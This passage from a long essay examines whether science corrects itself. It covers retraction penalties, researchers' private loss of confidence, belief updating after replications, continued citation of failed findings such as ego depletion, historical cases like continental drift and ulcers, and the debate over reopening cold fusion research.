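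The second audience in the cost model is the followers who reward a scientist for holding firm. These experiments suggest that members of the public with no stake in a finding don't do this. But none of the experiments recruited people with more to lose if the scientist concedes, such as patients who believe a treatment saved them or readers who bought a book about the finding.

### What a retraction does to a career

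Citations are a useful check on surveys, because they record what colleagues do rather than what people say they would think of an imaginary scientist. In *The career effects of scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) studied university scientists after a journal had retracted, or formally withdrawn, one of their papers. Citations of the scientists' earlier, unretracted papers fell by 10% on average compared with those of similar scientists who had no retractions. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that readers took the retraction as a sign that the earlier work was mediocre.

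They then compared retractions for fraud or misconduct with retractions for honest mistakes. Eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than less distinguished ones after misconduct, but there was no sign that eminence affected the penalty for an honest mistake.

It makes sense for colleagues to treat fraud and error differently, because fraud is stronger evidence that the rest of a scientist's work is unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers think there is a 20% chance that a scientist's other papers are unreliable. Careful scientists also make mistakes, so an honest mistake might be only 1.5 times as likely from an unreliable scientist as from a reliable one, and learning of it should raise readers' estimate to 27%. If fraud is 20 times as likely from an unreliable scientist, learning of it should raise their estimate to 83%.

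The Retraction Watch article also mentions a 2013 paper that found no drop in citations for scientists who came forward to retract their own work. This agrees with the surveys, but scientists with a long record of solid findings risk less by retracting one and may be readier to come forward. If so, that record might explain why their citations held up.

### Scientists who stop believing but don't say so

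In 2016 the social psychologist Dana Carney wrote that she no longer believed her findings on "power posing", the idea that an expansive posture changes people's feelings, behaviour and hormones. According to *On the Right Side of Being Wrong* in APS Observer, she pointed to a tiny sample, small effects and *p*-hacking, which means choosing data or analyses that make a weak result look convincing.

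Her statement prompted the Loss-of-Confidence Project. For *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) invited psychologists to say publicly that they had lost confidence in the main result of one of their papers because of their own mistake. They received 13 statements. Christopher Chabris wrote that in a 1992 study of chess masters he had tried several rules for discarding unusual data and picked an uncommon one that gave the result he expected. After a colleague questioned the statistics in their paper on hormones and make-up, Benedict Jones and Lisa DeBruine checked for a couple of days, found that the main result no longer held, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

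Richard Lucas described something closer to the motivated reasoning of Taber and Lodge's students. He had excluded some participants from a study of extraverts because they seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still found that explanation compelling, but he realised he would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as he wanted.

Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, about 37% of whom worked in psychology departments, and found that 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. When these scientists described the case for which they felt most responsible, just over half blamed a mistake or poor judgment by the researchers, and 52% mentioned questionable practices such as *p*-hacking. Only 17% of the cases were on public record, so about 115 of the roughly 139 scientists who had lost confidence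 in a finding had never said so publicly.

Embarrassment was a less common reason for this silence than one might expect. Those who hadn't spoken out could give several reasons:

- 68% were not sure enough of their doubts.
- 46% thought there was no need, because the finding had attracted little attention.
- 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings.
- 25% had no suitable place to publish the doubt, and 25% didn't know how best to express it.
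- 24% worried about how other people would see it.

People may not like to admit, even anonymously, that they are protecting their reputations, so the last figure may be too low. The survey also recruited through social media and mailing lists, so scientists with doubts about their own work may have been more likely to answer it. Even so, the answers suggest that a field could bring many of these doubts into the open just by making them easy to publish. Rohrer and colleagues propose a separate label for papers that authors withdraw voluntarily, because most retractions result from misconduct and honest authors may not want to be associated with it.

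The survey complicates the fourth step of the argument, that people give up wrong beliefs. These scientists had given theirs up privately, but their papers remained in the literature for others to cite. Pinker worries about people who keep defending claims that others have refuted. Here nobody was defending the findings, but other researchers had no way of knowing that.

### How far psychologists move when a replication comes in

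Rohrer's scientists described changes of mind that had already happened. Finding out how much evidence changes scientists' beliefs requires measuring those beliefs before and after the evidence arrives. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, did this with 1,096 psychologists. Each read summaries of up to three published findings that large teams were about to test again, and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivially small. A year or more later, after the teams had finished, the psychologists read summaries of the new results and estimated both again.

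McDiarmid compared their answers with those of a Bayesian model that combined each person's own prior with the replication. He treated both as bell curves and gave more weight to the narrower, more precise one. In one of his examples, a psychologist guesses that an effect is 0.25 standard deviations and is 85% sure that it is bigger than a trivial 0.1. The replication finds an effect of 0.05 with a much smaller margin of error, so it counts for about eight times as much as the psychologist's guess. The combined estimate is 0.07, and the psychologist should now be only 27% sure that the effect is bigger than 0.1.

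When the replications pointed downward, the psychologists' average confidence fell from 63% to 28%, a large change but still well above the model's 5%. When the replications pointed upward, their confidence rose from 68% to 80%, below the model's 97%.

| | Before the replication | After it | What the model advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication pointed downward | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Replication pointed upward | 68% | 80% | 97% |

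The model assumes that people accept the replication as a fair test of the original effect. A psychologist who didn't could reasonably move less. Suppose they see a disappointing result and think there is a 40% chance that the replication missed the point of the original study and so showed nothing. They should then keep 40% of their old confidence and take 60% of the model's. For the average psychologist this gives about 28%, which is where they ended up. The same explanation for the cases where confidence rose would require about 60% doubt. The psychologists were therefore slower to accept good news about a finding than bad news, which is hard to explain as a wish to protect their field's results.

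But doubts about the replications can't explain the whole shortfall. McDiarmid found that even when psychologists had given the replication the top rating for quality and had seen only minor differences from the original study, they still had 17% confidence when they should have had 4% according to the model.

He also looked for signs that the psychologists were protecting beliefs they liked. Some had seen the replication plans beforehand and predicted how much various results would change their minds. Wishful reasoners should move less than they predicted, but these psychologists moved slightly further than predicted when the evidence went against an effect, and about 10 points further when it supported one. Psychologists who had been confident in an effect did not become noticeably more critical of a replication after seeing it fail. Those who had strongly hoped a finding would hold up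 lost more confidence than others, mainly because they had started with more. Among psychologists who had started equally confident, the more invested ones ended up slightly more confident, but the difference was barely distinguishable from chance.

People who rated themselves as experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning did no better than anyone else. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility moved a little further towards the evidence.

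This is much more encouraging than the results of the political experiments, but the psychologists had less at stake than most partisans or discoverers. Few are likely to have had careers or friendships that depended on the published social psychology findings they were judging. Many may also have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to look open to evidence. And because they were answering a survey, they would have lost no standing by holding on to a belief, so it wasn't fear of embarrassment in front of colleagues that changed their minds.

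Other scientists have changed their beliefs too much. *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, a conference abstract from Metascience, describes 214 scientists working on large replication projects. They reported their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and after seeing everyone's. If a result was not statistically significant, meaning that it could easily have arisen by chance, their belief in the original claim fell sharply, and the size of the effect made little difference. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so scientists who react like this will sometimes discard true claims. The ulcer researchers who gave up on bacteria after Palmer's study made a similar mistake, though his study was large.

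The two results may be compatible. Scientists who run a replication know how carefully they did it and may trust it more than people who read a one-page summary do. They may also treat significance as a yes or no, which would make them change their beliefs too much whenever a result isn't significant.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Both kinds of mistake are easier to make when scientists decide what a result means after they have seen it. In an adversarial collaboration, rivals design the test together and write down beforehand what each theory predicts and which results would count against it. Often a neutral group collects the data, and everyone commits to publishing whatever it finds.

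A hypothetical example shows how much the agreement can change people's beliefs. A proponent is 90% sure of a theory and an opponent is 10% sure. They agree that their experiment will give a positive result 80% of the time if the theory is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The result is negative, which is 4.5 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. The proponent's confidence should fall to 67%, the opponent's to about 2%, and that of a bystander who started at 50% to 18%.

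Without the agreement, the proponent might decide afterwards that there was an even chance the experiment could never have detected the effect. A negative result would then be only about 1.6 times as likely if the theory were false as if it were true, and the proponent would still be 85% sure of the theory. The same result is stronger evidence when the two sides settle the quality of the test beforehand.

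The agreement also makes it hard for the proponent to call the test unfair after losing, because everyone in the field knows that the proponent accepted it. Respondents to the survey by Ebersole and colleagues judged that a failed replication hurt a researcher's reputation most if the researcher criticised it, and criticism would probably look worse still from someone who had helped to design the experiment. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study who said beforehand how much a result would change their beliefs changed them at least that much, though they had not built their careers on the findings.

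An adversarial collaboration is still unlikely to produce a dramatic conversion. In the example, the proponent is 67% sure of the theory after it fails an agreed test, and can honestly say it is probably true. A second failure of the same kind should lower that confidence to 31%. Real theories also depend on side assumptions, such as how to measure a mental state, and a proponent can give up one of those and keep the theory. Rivals who expect this have to agree beforehand on which assumptions the test will put at risk. That can be difficult, because each side would prefer to risk only the parts of its theory that it could do without.

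## Do refuted findings and theories drop out of science?

Science's self-correction depends less on whether particular scientists change their minds than on whether everyone else stops building on work that has failed a fair test. The more published work fails, the bigger that task is.

### How much there is to correct

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. For 98 of the papers the researchers collected new data, and for the other 66 they used existing data that the original study had not used.

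Researchers usually count a replication as a success if it gives a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By that measure, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The effects were also weaker in the replications. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications.

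The drop matters to anyone who plans to build on the work. A researcher who expects a correlation of 0.25 needs about 120 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true figure is 0.10, a study of that size will miss it four times in five, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take nearly 800 people.

The 49.3% also depends on the measure. Tyner and colleagues scored the replications in 13 ways and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so critics and defenders of social science could each cite an accurate figure to support their view. The highest rate comes from pooling each original study with its replication and asking whether the combined evidence still shows an effect, so the original result counts in its own favour. The lowest comes from asking whether the original effect falls within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that finds a much larger effect than the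 original counts as a failure.

Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the researchers tested only positive results, and a study is more likely to produce a positive result if luck has pushed its numbers up. A replication doesn't benefit from that luck. The researchers completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, depending partly on which were practical to repeat, and the rest might have done better or worse.

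### What one failed replication proves

A replication can fail even when the original claim is true. The typical replication in Tyner's project had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so a failure nearly rules out an effect of that size, but the true effect may be smaller. With 545 people, the median sample in the replications, a true correlation of 0.10 comes out significant only about 65% of the time. Someone who initially thought correlations of 0.10 and zero were equally likely should still be about 27% sure that the correlation is real after one failed replication.

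It can also be unclear whether the new study tests the same claim. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. Each choice involves an assumption about why the original effect occurred.

Replicators make mistakes too. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* collects cases from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which in 2015 reported on its attempts to repeat 100 studies from 2008. In these cases the original authors found something wrong with the replicators' data, but the project still listed the studies as failures. Such cases probably don't explain most failures. The Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due* to poor replication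 reports that when researchers repeated some of the disputed replications more carefully, the findings still did not replicate.

A successful replication doesn't settle the matter either, since the new study may share a flaw with the old one. Tyner and colleagues conclude that the real problem is overconfidence in single studies. This suggests that researchers in a self-correcting field may go on citing a finding after one failed replication, but should rely on it less and mention the failure.

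### What happens to the citations

By that standard, psychologists do badly. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, tracked citations of 98 articles from 2008 that the Reproducibility Project tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced an article's later citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference he could not distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication.

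In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found a larger effect in a larger sample. For 228 papers that had failed to replicate, they compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier citations. Average citations fell from about 24 a year to 21, or 14%, and the gap widened over time. They calculated that a study needs about 100 papers that failed to replicate to have a good chance of detecting the initial drop, which may be why smaller studies missed it.

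Unlike von Hippel, Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated. They acknowledge that citations of the papers they studied might have fallen even if nobody had tried to replicate them, because psychologists were losing faith in small, surprising experiments throughout this period. They also counted critical citations along with approving ones, so approving citations probably fell by somewhat more than 14%.

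Citations could fall this little without much stubbornness among authors. Suppose one author in ten has heard about a failed replication, and half of those drop the citation. Citations then fall by 5%, even though half of the informed authors responded as self-correction requires. Von Hippel's 3% doesn't measure how many authors had heard about the failure, because it leaves out those who heard and stopped citing the original study.

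In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap hardly changed after the replications came out. Only 12% of later citations of the nonreplicable papers acknowledged the failure to replicate.

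The press release misreported "153 more citations" as "153 times more". Andrew Gelman pointed out the mistake on his statistics blog, in a 2024 post also called *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. He also agreed with a reader, Carol Ting, that it was wrong to sort papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether one replication passed a significance threshold.

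The gap may not be general. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that it is small and not significant in the psychology project alone. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) examined 190 replications and found that a paper's citation count did not predict whether it would replicate. The evidence that a failed replication changes a paper's citations only slightly is much stronger than the evidence that false findings are cited more.

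Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data also include prediction markets, in which experts bet on whether each finding would replicate before anyone had tried. The experts predicted well, and the papers they doubted had more citations. So there was a good deal of private doubt about these papers while they were being cited, and researchers could cite them without hearing it. In the cost model, a large share of colleagues privately rejected the claim, but few had any occasion to say so.

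Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting papers, though they say they can't test this. A reader of Gelman's blog offered a simpler explanation. Surprising results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention, so the same pattern would appear even if reviewers treated every paper alike.

The newest evidence comes from a library of replications kept by the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT). *Did you know this study was replicated?* by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler puts the library's size at more than 2,100 pairs of original and repeat studies. *Explore replication and reproduction evidence*, on the library's website, reports no apparent link between how a replication turned out and how often people cited the original afterwards. Citations kept growing after both failures and successes. FORRT warns that this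 is only a description, because researchers don't choose at random which studies to repeat and citations tend to accumulate anyway.

The three researchers are also comparing studies that failed to replicate with similar studies that nobody has repeated. They presented preliminary results in May 2026 in a talk called *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*. The comparison should address the main weakness of Clark's study if the matched studies really are similar.

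| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel | Failed and successful replications of 98 articles | Citations 5–9% lower after failure, not distinguishable from zero |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 failed papers before and after the failure | Citations 14% lower |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 papers that did or did not replicate | Failed papers had 16 more citations a year, before and after |
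| FORRT | Originals in its library, by outcome of the replication | No apparent difference |

### Citing a finding without believing it

Authors may cite a paper to criticise it, borrow its method or give some history, so its citation count could hold steady even if most researchers stopped believing its findings. Reading what the citing authors wrote would show whether that had happened.

*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examines citations of the original studies of four psychological effects. The researchers chose cases where the replication had 23 to 211 times as many participants as the original study, and so provided far stronger evidence. The original studies reported that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it, that smiling by holding a pen in the teeth makes cartoons funnier, that reminders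 of money make people favour free markets, and that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative.

| Effect | People in the original study | People in the replication | Original effect | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control runs down ("ego depletion") | 67 | 2,141 | 2.05 | 0.04 |
| Smiling makes cartoons funnier | 92 | 2,124 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Money and free markets | 30 | 6,333 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
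| The flag and conservatism | 70 | 4,896 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The effects are in standard deviations, except for the cartoons, where they are points on a rating scale.

The team read 604 articles that cited the original studies in the year before the replication or in the years after it. They classed each citation as favourable, unfavourable or neither, and a second reader checked every classification. The classifications showed no collapse in belief. For the smiling study, the share of favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of unfavourable ones rose from zero to 7%. Most articles that cited the studies of smiling and self-control did not mention the replication.

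Authors who mentioned the replication and still cited the original favourably often gave no reason. Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 articles that did this, 31 of which included a defence of the original study. Across all the articles that cited both studies, they counted 58 defences. Of these, 45 were based on differences in method or circumstances, 11 on other supporting evidence, and two on the replicators' alleged lack of expertise. The defenders were mostly people with no obvious personal stake in the finding. Of the 45 articles that contained a defence, original authors contributed to three and their former collaborators to nine.

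The psychologists McDiarmid surveyed lost confidence in findings that had failed to replicate, though less than the evidence warranted. Hardwicke found little sign of such a change in published papers. One reason may be that McDiarmid showed participants the replication, whereas an author can finish a paper without coming across it.

### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the hardest of the four cases to reconcile with the belief that science corrects itself. The idea is that self-control tires with use, like a muscle. In the 1998 study, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had just resisted chocolate did worse on a difficult puzzle. Hundreds of experiments followed. According to *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled them and found a medium-to-large effect, but later analysts concluded that the published studies were biased because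 journals and authors had favoured positive results.

Hagger then helped to organise a new test in 23 laboratories, which found an effect indistinguishable from zero. *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* describes how the organisers asked proponents of the theory for support, and how one group supplied the task. The test therefore had some of the advantages of an adversarial collaboration.

The 1998 paper received 191 citations in 2015, the year before the result of the 23-laboratory test came out, and 199 in 2019. Favourable citations went from 79% to 77% of the total, and about a fifth of the citing articles mentioned the test. When another large multi-laboratory test appeared, Englert and Bertrams (2021) argued in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that it was also inconclusive.

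The defenders may turn out to be right about some version of the theory. But more than three quarters of the researchers who cite the 1998 paper cite it with approval, and most of their readers will see no mention of the failure. The third step of the argument relies on embarrassment, which depends on the audience knowing about the refutation, and here most of the audience apparently doesn't.

*Psychology, replication & beyond* compares disputes in psychology to trench warfare, in which researchers abandon a hypothesis mainly because they lose interest in it. If so, refuted ideas do eventually disappear, but sound ideas that have gone out of fashion disappear too.

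The pattern extends beyond psychology. *The slow path to self-correction in science*, an article in the Brazilian research magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, describes a 2007 study of the claims that vitamin E protects the heart, beta-carotene prevents cancer and oestrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease. All three claims came from observational studies, which compare people who take a substance with people who don't. Randomised trials later refuted them. Citations of the original studies fell only slowly, and many researchers kept citing them favourably.

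### When a false result costs money

Chemists have sometimes corrected errors much faster. In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, von Hippel writes that Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the most eminent chemists in Germany, announced in 1900 that he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Ammonia was the key to artificial fertiliser, and Ostwald offered his process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. BASF had a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, check it, but he could never get more than a few drops. Bosch eventually worked out that the nitrogen in the ammonia was coming from iron nitride, an impurity in the iron that Ostwald had used to speed up the reaction.

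Ostwald responded by complaining to BASF about its "newly hired, inexperienced, know-nothing chemist". But he couldn't make the process work either, and he withdrew his patent application. Nine years after Ostwald's announcement, Fritz Haber found a method that did work. The correction didn't depend on Ostwald's embarrassment, because BASF needed a process that produced ammonia it could sell.

Von Hippel thinks cold fusion dropped out of science in the same way. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory apparatus. Because the result would have transformed the energy supply, other laboratories tried to reproduce it at once. Within six months several had failed, and the US Department of Energy had decided not to support further work. A few believers kept working on it, but the rest of the field moved on.

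His explanation is that chemists need their results to work outside the laboratory and that their experiments leave less room for excuses. If a second chemist uses the same temperature, pressure and catalyst and gets a different result, one of the two has made a mistake. A psychologist can say that the participants, the country or the decade was different. Three quarters of the defences that Hardwicke and colleagues counted were of this kind. Such a defence may be correct, but if any failure can be explained by some unspecified difference in circumstances, no replication can refute the theory.

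Practical importance doesn't always get a wrong belief dropped quickly. Doctors had good reason to care whether vitamin E protects the heart, but they were still slow to give up the idea that it does. Haber spent years on a plan to extract gold from sea water to pay Germany's war reparations, relying on an estimate published in 1878 of 65 micrograms per litre. When he went to sea to do it in 1923, he found less than a ten-thousandth of that. The estimate had lasted 45 years because nobody had needed an accurate one.

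### Planck's remark about funerals

The physicist Max Planck thought that scientists rarely correct themselves. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up familiar with it, rather than because the opponents are convinced. He was describing his early disputes over the theory of heat, in which he felt he couldn't get a hearing against established figures, including Ostwald.

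If Planck is right, the fourth step of the argument is false for individuals, and fields correct themselves only as fast as people leave them. Suppose that scientists work for 40 years, that a field has equal numbers of every age, that 90% of its members reject a new theory, and that every newcomer accepts it. If nobody changes their mind, opposition falls to about 79% after five years and 45% after 20. A field that moves much faster must contain people who changed their minds.

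Ostwald was one such person. He had long argued that atoms were only a convenient fiction, but around 1909, in his fifties, he announced that new experiments had convinced him they were real. One convert doesn't refute Planck's remark, which is about what usually happens. Two larger changes of theory are a better test.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. He pointed out that Africa and South America fit together well and that matching fossils and rock formations lie on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea. Their best objection was that Wegener had no plausible explanation of what force could move a continent. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. Wegener died on an expedition to Greenland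 in 1930 with his theory still out of favour.

The evidence that settled the question came from the sea floor. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards on both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge saw that this would leave a magnetic trace, because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time and molten rock records the field's direction as it cools. If Hess was right, the sea floor should carry magnetic stripes parallel to the ridges, with the pattern on one side mirroring the pattern on the other.

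In 1966 researchers published a survey of a ridge in the Pacific that showed almost exactly this pattern. The widths of the stripes agreed with the dates of magnetic reversals worked out from volcanic rock on land. It is hard to think of another reason why they would match, so the likelihood ratio was very large. By the end of the 1960s most Earth scientists had accepted drift as part of a wider theory, plate tectonics.

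This change was far too fast to fit Planck's claim that a new theory wins because its opponents die out. Retirement would have replaced only about an eighth of the field in five years. The Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson had opposed continental drift until he was about 50, and in the 1960s he became one of the main architects of plate tectonics. Jeffreys, who lived until 1989, never accepted the new theory, but the field did so during his lifetime.

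The half-century before 1963 counts just as much against Planck's account. In that time almost everyone who had first rejected Wegener's theory retired or died, but most of their successors rejected it too, because their teachers and textbooks did. A new generation helps a true theory only if someone has made the newcomers familiar with it.

### Ulcers

The bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers had been out of favour since Palmer's 1954 study. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it, publishing their first reports in 1983 and 1984. Finding bacteria in ulcer patients did not show that bacteria caused the ulcers, since many healthy people carry the same bacterium. Marshall's experiment on himself showed that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, but he did not develop an ulcer.

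Drugs that reduce stomach acid healed ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them. From the late 1980s, researchers found in trials that ulcers mostly did not return if antibiotics eliminated the bacterium. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium.

| | Continental drift | Bacterial cause of ulcers |
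|---|---|---|
| Early proposal | 1912 | 1875 |
| Main reason for rejecting it | No known force could move continents | Palmer found no bacteria in more than 1,000 patients |
| Revival | Early 1960s | 1979–1984 |
| Evidence that settled it | Mirror-image magnetic stripes on the sea floor, 1966 | Trials in which ulcers stayed away after antibiotics, late 1980s to early 1990s |
| Broad acceptance | End of the 1960s | Mid-1990s |

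Medical opinion on ulcers took about a decade to change after the first reports, compared with a few years for opinion on drift. Retirement would have replaced about a quarter of the field in that time, so many doctors must have changed their minds too. The difference in speed conflicts with part of von Hippel's explanation. Ulcers mattered to millions of patients, while drift had little immediate practical use, yet geologists changed their minds faster. They had a precise prediction that one survey could confirm, whereas ulcer researchers had to treat patients and then wait to see whether the ulcers returned.

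In both cases the critics had a reasonable objection, and the field changed its mind soon after someone answered it. Neither case suggests that earlier embarrassment would have helped. Before the 1960s, social pressure in geology worked against Wegener's supporters.

Continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers are also cases where scientists eventually accepted the correct theory. Historians seldom write about true theories that were rejected and never revived, so these two cases can show how fields correct themselves but not how often they do.

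### What has helped

Preregistration is the main reform aimed at keeping false findings out of journals. Without it, a researcher who runs five independent analyses of data containing no real effect has a 23% chance that at least one will look significant, and may sincerely believe that the successful one was the right one all along. Committing to a single analysis beforehand lowers the chance to 5%.

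Evidence that this has improved the literature is encouraging but indirect. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* reports that published findings have become stronger in every area of psychology. Leading journals, which used to publish less robust results than other journals on average, now publish more robust ones. But psychologists adopted several reforms at once, including larger samples, so the improvement is hard to attribute to any one of them. Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend in replication rates between 2009 and 2018, though preregistration was still new for much of that time and their sample for each year was small.

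Serra-Garcia and Gneezy favour a stronger version, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to accept the study before anyone has collected the data, so reviewers can't lower their standards for an exciting result.

Other reforms try to make refutations harder to miss. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, tested in three experiments how people respond to a failed replication. Belief in the original finding fell sharply when the replication appeared in the same journal as the original study, and when the original authors acknowledged that the new result invalidated their conclusion. It fell less when the replication appeared in a different journal. An editor who refuses to print replications of the journal's own papers may therefore prolong belief in a false finding.

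Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that researchers cite papers significantly less often after a journal retracts them. This may be because a retraction attaches a warning to the paper itself, whereas a failed replication is usually a separate article that readers have to find. But journals can't simply retract every paper that fails to replicate, because one failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong.

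FORRT is trying to attach the information in a milder form. Its project *Making Replications Count* offers a browser extension that shows known replications beside search results and a plug-in that marks studies in a researcher's reference library. Replications are often missing from Wikipedia too. In *Wikipedia citations to FReD replication pairs* (2026), a pilot study of the English Wikipedia, articles cited 422 of the original studies in the FReD library. Only 54 of these, about 13%, were cited alongside a replication in at least one article.

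It is still unknown whether such tools change what scientists write. The group has registered a randomised trial in which it notifies some preprint authors about relevant replications. Preprints are papers posted before formal publication, so authors who get the notice can still revise them. The trial should therefore help to separate scientists who ignore a refutation from those who never heard of it.

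## Can embarrassment also silence ideas that are true or undecided?

Embarrassment, like a warning beside a paper, helps only if the idea really is wrong. Scientists lose more by defending an idea when more of their colleagues think it has been refuted, and those colleagues can be mistaken, as most were for decades about whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The majority can still discover its mistake if someone keeps testing the rejected idea, but that is less likely when colleagues look down on anyone who tests it, whatever the result.

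### A subject with a bad name

The philosopher Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls this situation a reputation trap. He was working on catastrophic risks and worried that scientists might ignore a real danger because the people warning of it seemed unreliable. Once a subject gets a bad reputation, competent researchers avoid it to protect their own. Outsiders discount whatever the remaining researchers report because the subject is disreputable. The subject therefore never produces respected results, and outsiders take this as proof that it deserves its reputation.

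The trap makes a lack of positive results harder to interpret. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true. A respected laboratory that looked for the effect would have an 80% chance of finding it if it were real, and would never report it if it weren't. If thirty years pass and no respected laboratory reports the effect, how much the person's confidence should fall depends on whether any of them looked.

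| Chance that a respected laboratory looked | Chance of silence if the claim is true | Chance of silence if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% | 6% |
| 10% | 92% | 100% | 9% |

If hardly anyone has investigated a claim, silence about it is almost no evidence either way. But that gives a person no reason to think the claim more than 10% likely. Price needs separate evidence that an idea in a reputation trap has merit. His main example is cold fusion.

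### The case for reopening cold fusion

Von Hippel treats cold fusion as an error that chemists caught quickly. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, describe the same events as a failure of scientific judgment. They disclose that Messinger and Metzler belong to a government-funded team at MIT that studies cold fusion.

Some defenders of cold fusion research argue that the well-known failed replications weren't really replications. Fleischmann and Pons had announced their result at a press conference and published only a partial description of the experiment, so other laboratories had to guess how to prepare the palladium electrodes and load them with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fleischmann and Pons also reported excess heat in only 10 to 20% of their electrodes, while a well-known attempt at MIT tested one. If the effect appears in 15% of electrodes, testing one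 will miss it 85% of the time, and a laboratory would need to test 19 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Ridicule then made the verdict on cold fusion hard to reverse. In a 1990 article called "The embarrassment of cold fusion", David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, suggested that some "unrestrained mockery" might have killed the idea sooner. Messinger and colleagues reply that this advice works only with hindsight, when everyone knows whom to mock. Lindley's models of healthy confidence were Lord Kelvin, who wrongly dismissed the geologists' estimates of the Earth's age, and Ernest Rutherford, who wrongly dismissed atomic power.

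The physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute, described how the ridicule affected the reception of new results. In December 1993 his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi told the physics faculty at the University of Rome that new experiments had answered the main criticisms. He said excess heat appeared almost every time once the palladium held at least 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms. The professors listened politely, but their questions showed that they hadn't taken it in. Goodstein thought they left with only the sad impression that a fine scientist was still obsessed.

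Price also argues that the worse it would be to dismiss an idea wrongly, the less likely the idea has to be before it deserves a look. Missing out on a cheap, clean source of energy would be a great loss. Suppose $10 million of research would settle the question, and a working device would be worth $100 billion. The research is then worth paying for if the chance of success is better than one in 10,000.

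The principle is sound, but the same arithmetic would justify funding any inventor of a perpetual motion machine who promised a large enough payoff. A physicist who puts the chance of success far below one in 10,000 can accept the principle and still refuse to fund the work. So the probability matters most, and physicists have specific reasons to doubt that it is high enough.

### Why most physicists reject it

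*Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) summarizes two reviews by the US Department of Energy. Deuterium nuclei repel each other and typically have to come within about 0.00001 nanometres to fuse. Packing deuterium into palladium doesn't bring them close enough, because they stay at least 0.17 nanometres apart. That is more than twice the distance between the two atoms in a molecule of deuterium gas, where fusion is so rare that a cloud of the gas with the mass of the Sun would produce about one fusion a year.

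Deuterium fusion also produces a neutron about half the time and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, the other half. One watt of heat from fusion should come with about a trillion neutrons and tritium nuclei every second. Experimenters found far fewer neutrons than that, and only occasional bursts of tritium that nobody could repeat.

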